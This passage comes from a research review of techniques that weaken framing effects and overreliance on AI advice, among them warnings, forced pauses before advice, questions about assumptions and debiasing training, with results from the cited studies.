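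But neither experiment had a group that made the choices without an extra task or instruction. Telling people to trust their gut may have widened the gap, in which case the scientist instruction would look more helpful than it was. Thomas and Millar acknowledge that the memory task may have used up attention that people needed for the decisions. The benefit to younger adults is especially uncertain because *Eliminating Risk Biases in Elderly Decision-Making*, which appears to describe the same two experiments, reports a smaller framing effect in older adults but no change in younger ones.

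People who did the calculations or followed the scientist instruction gambled 43% to 48% of the time under either wording. Many of them probably had a settled attitude to risk. Picking at random, after working out that the options were equal on average, would also close the gap between the wordings, but their individual rates of gambling varied much more than random picking would produce.

An application could easily give its owner the scientist instruction before every decision. The instruction would probably help most when the options have numbers to compare, as plans A and B do, because a question without numbers leaves the owner less to calculate.

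### Warnings and how much people care

A warning tells people that the wording might mislead them. In the best-known test of warnings against framing, Cheng and Wu (2010) found that people who felt less involved in the decision needed a stronger warning for it to work.

Caring about a decision may make an owner more susceptible to framing. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* reports two studies in which greater involvement made the framing effect larger for the disease problem. Its explanation is that the outcomes are emotional, since people react strongly to deaths that are certain. Involvement made the effect smaller for choices that rested on rational considerations. A message such as "This decision is important, so think carefully" might therefore backfire if the owner is already upset about losing customers' records.

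A warning also has to come early enough. LSE's *Research creates framework for mitigating organisational bias* summarizes a review of 100 experiments by Barbara Fasolo, Claire Heard and Irene Scopelliti. They concluded that training and warnings suit the early stages of a decision, when people are still looking for information and options. Once people have their options, they recommend changing how the choice is presented. An agent usually asks its question at that later stage, which favors complete descriptions over warnings. The reviewers add that changing the presentation requires people to trust whoever arranges it, which is another reason to use a fixed template.

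### Forced pauses before an AI's advice

Researchers on AI advice use the term "cognitive forcing function" for anything that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think before going on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on a task about food. People looked at a picture of a meal, removed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The interruptions were:

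- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Update:** the person answered first, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

Other participants saw the advice immediately or had no AI. The results come from 199 people, who each used two versions of the system. The three interruptions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

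| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The pauses reduced overreliance (following an AI's advice when it is wrong) by 16 percentage points, but they did not improve overall accuracy. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the figures imply that accuracy on the questions with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also says that the pauses in this experiment made people rely less on correct advice.

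As with hearing both sides, the value of a pause depends on how often the adviser is wrong. By these figures, a pause would do more good than harm if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. If people also had to pick the best replacement, that threshold would rise to two times in five. These are rough estimates, and a pause could be worthwhile at a lower error rate if following bad advice would do much more harm than rejecting good advice.

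Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, because people who trusted and liked the system did worse when its advice was wrong. The trade-off looks weaker in the average ratings. With pauses, people found the system more complex but did not find the task harder. They rated it slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance.

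Pauses helped people spot the AI's mistake whether or not they enjoyed thinking, so the claim that pauses mainly help those who do needs care. When the AI was wrong, pauses raised the share who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking), and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The first group gained more on a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement. Its share rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to about 6% among the rest.

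Forced pauses have failed in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of interruption did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014), whose title reports the "ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies" against biases in diagnosis. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, the AI gave only part of its explanation so that people had to work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, people followed wrong advice less often than they did with no explanation, but more often than they did with a full one.

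A pause could weaken a recommendation's influence on the shop's owner. If the application hid the agent's preferred plan until the owner had chosen one, the owner would make that first choice without knowing the agent's preference. The owner would still be responding to the wording "recovers 200 records", because the question has to be read before it can be answered.

### What the extra effort buys

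Experiments from 2026 show that some interruptions take much more effort than others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before accepting or rejecting its draft. Some first answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, others answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, and the rest answered both sets or none.

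The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load, but users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that combining several kinds of questions may be useless or even harmful. For the failing disk, a question about assumptions might be "What does plan A assume about where else these records exist?" This directs the owner to the old backup, which a general instruction to think harder would not do.

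Other interruptions are tiring. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with several versions designed to slow people down. Every slower version raised overall workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and many made writing with AI feel like more work than writing alone. One participant, who lost access to a response before finishing it and had to reveal it again, called this "a waste of time".

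A simple wait seems to be less of a burden. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 240 people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an AI's answers. More than three-quarters of those who waited 20 seconds noticed the delay, but longer waits did not detectably raise any of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings. Time still matters when a decision is urgent. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that when people had enough time, working alone before using an AI best preserved the quality of their essays. Under time pressure, people who had the AI from the start wrote better essays. An owner with hours to choose a repair has time to think first, but one whose disk will fail in ten minutes may not.

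Mental effort can also strengthen framing effects. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot before making a choice. The simple conversation asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The complex one described musicians by comparing them with each other (the third might perform as often as the second for half the pay of the first), then asked people to remember the details of the fourth. The complex conversation took more mental effort and increased some of the framing effects, along with some people's preference for keeping things as they were. A long questionnaire before the repair decision might likewise make the owner's choice depend more on the agent's wording.

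### Typical effects of debiasing

Training is meant to help with decisions nobody has foreseen. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of such training among students, with 10,941 participants. In its main estimate, based on 41 of the studies, training produced an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.39. If half of untrained students fell for a bias, an improvement of that size would mean about 40% of trained students did.

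The true effect may be smaller, because all the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias and there was some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Swaryandini and colleagues also leave open how deep the learning is and whether it transfers to decisions outside the classroom. The average covers many biases, including confirmation bias, and some proved hard to change, so it can't be used to predict the effect on framing.

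In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues taught statistical concepts to 95 second-year students and 100 residents in Argentina and found that the framing effect was smaller afterwards. This is encouraging for people who make medical decisions every week, but a shop owner is unlikely to take a statistics course before approving a repair.

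*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) covers a wider range of techniques, from considering the opposite to visual aids. Of the 87 studies it reviewed, 14 were about framing, and 60 (69%) tested something that was at least partly successful. That is a low standard, since a study like Woodhead's could meet it because of the younger adults alone, and the count doesn't measure how large the successes were. The review rated the studies' quality at 69% on average, ranging from 26% to 93%, and named transfer to real life as one of the field's main challenges.

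### Telling useful effort from mere load

A technique merely adds load if it makes people spend more time or report more effort without narrowing the framing gap or improving accuracy. Testing for this requires a group that answers the ordinary question, and ideally another that spends the same effort on something irrelevant, as Woodhead's control group did. Researchers also have to measure time or effort, the framing gap and accuracy in the same experiment, and few of the experiments described here measured all three.

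Small studies will tend to make effective techniques look like wasted effort, because extra effort is much easier to detect than a narrower framing gap. Thomas and Millar found a five-second difference in decision time with only 272 people. To rule out even a five-point reduction in the framing gap, an experiment would need more than a thousand people in each of four groups, covering both wordings with and without the technique. None of these experiments was close to that size, so none proves that a technique fails to reduce the gap.

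Brief written reasons take time to write, and LeBoeuf and Shafir found that they did not reduce framing effects across seven problems, including one where a reduction would have been hard to miss. A box that says "Please explain your choice" may still be useful as a record of the decision, but an application should not count on it to correct for the question's framing. Both studies of listing advantages and disadvantages used groups too small to show whether it helps. The evidence conflicts on how involvement affects whether warnings work, and nobody has shown whether people keep reading a warning that appears before every decision.

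If Thomas and Millar's results hold up, the scientist instruction does not fit the description, because people who received it gave more consistent answers after thinking for a few extra seconds. Repeating the study with a group given no special instruction would show how much of the improvement came from the instruction.

Forced pauses are harder to classify as useful or as mere added work, because their effect depends on the adviser. In Buçinca's experiment, they more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but they also made the system seem more complex and did not raise overall accuracy. Ghosh's questions about assumptions have the best record on AI advice, reducing overreliance without adding load. The three interruptions that failed in the psychiatric study are the most likely to have added only work. For the frictions that raised workload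 compared with plain ChatGPT, the ratings alone can't show whether the extra work led to better decisions. The AI facilitator that helped hiring groups did not detectably raise their NASA-TLX workload ratings, so people can reach better answers without feeling that they are working harder.
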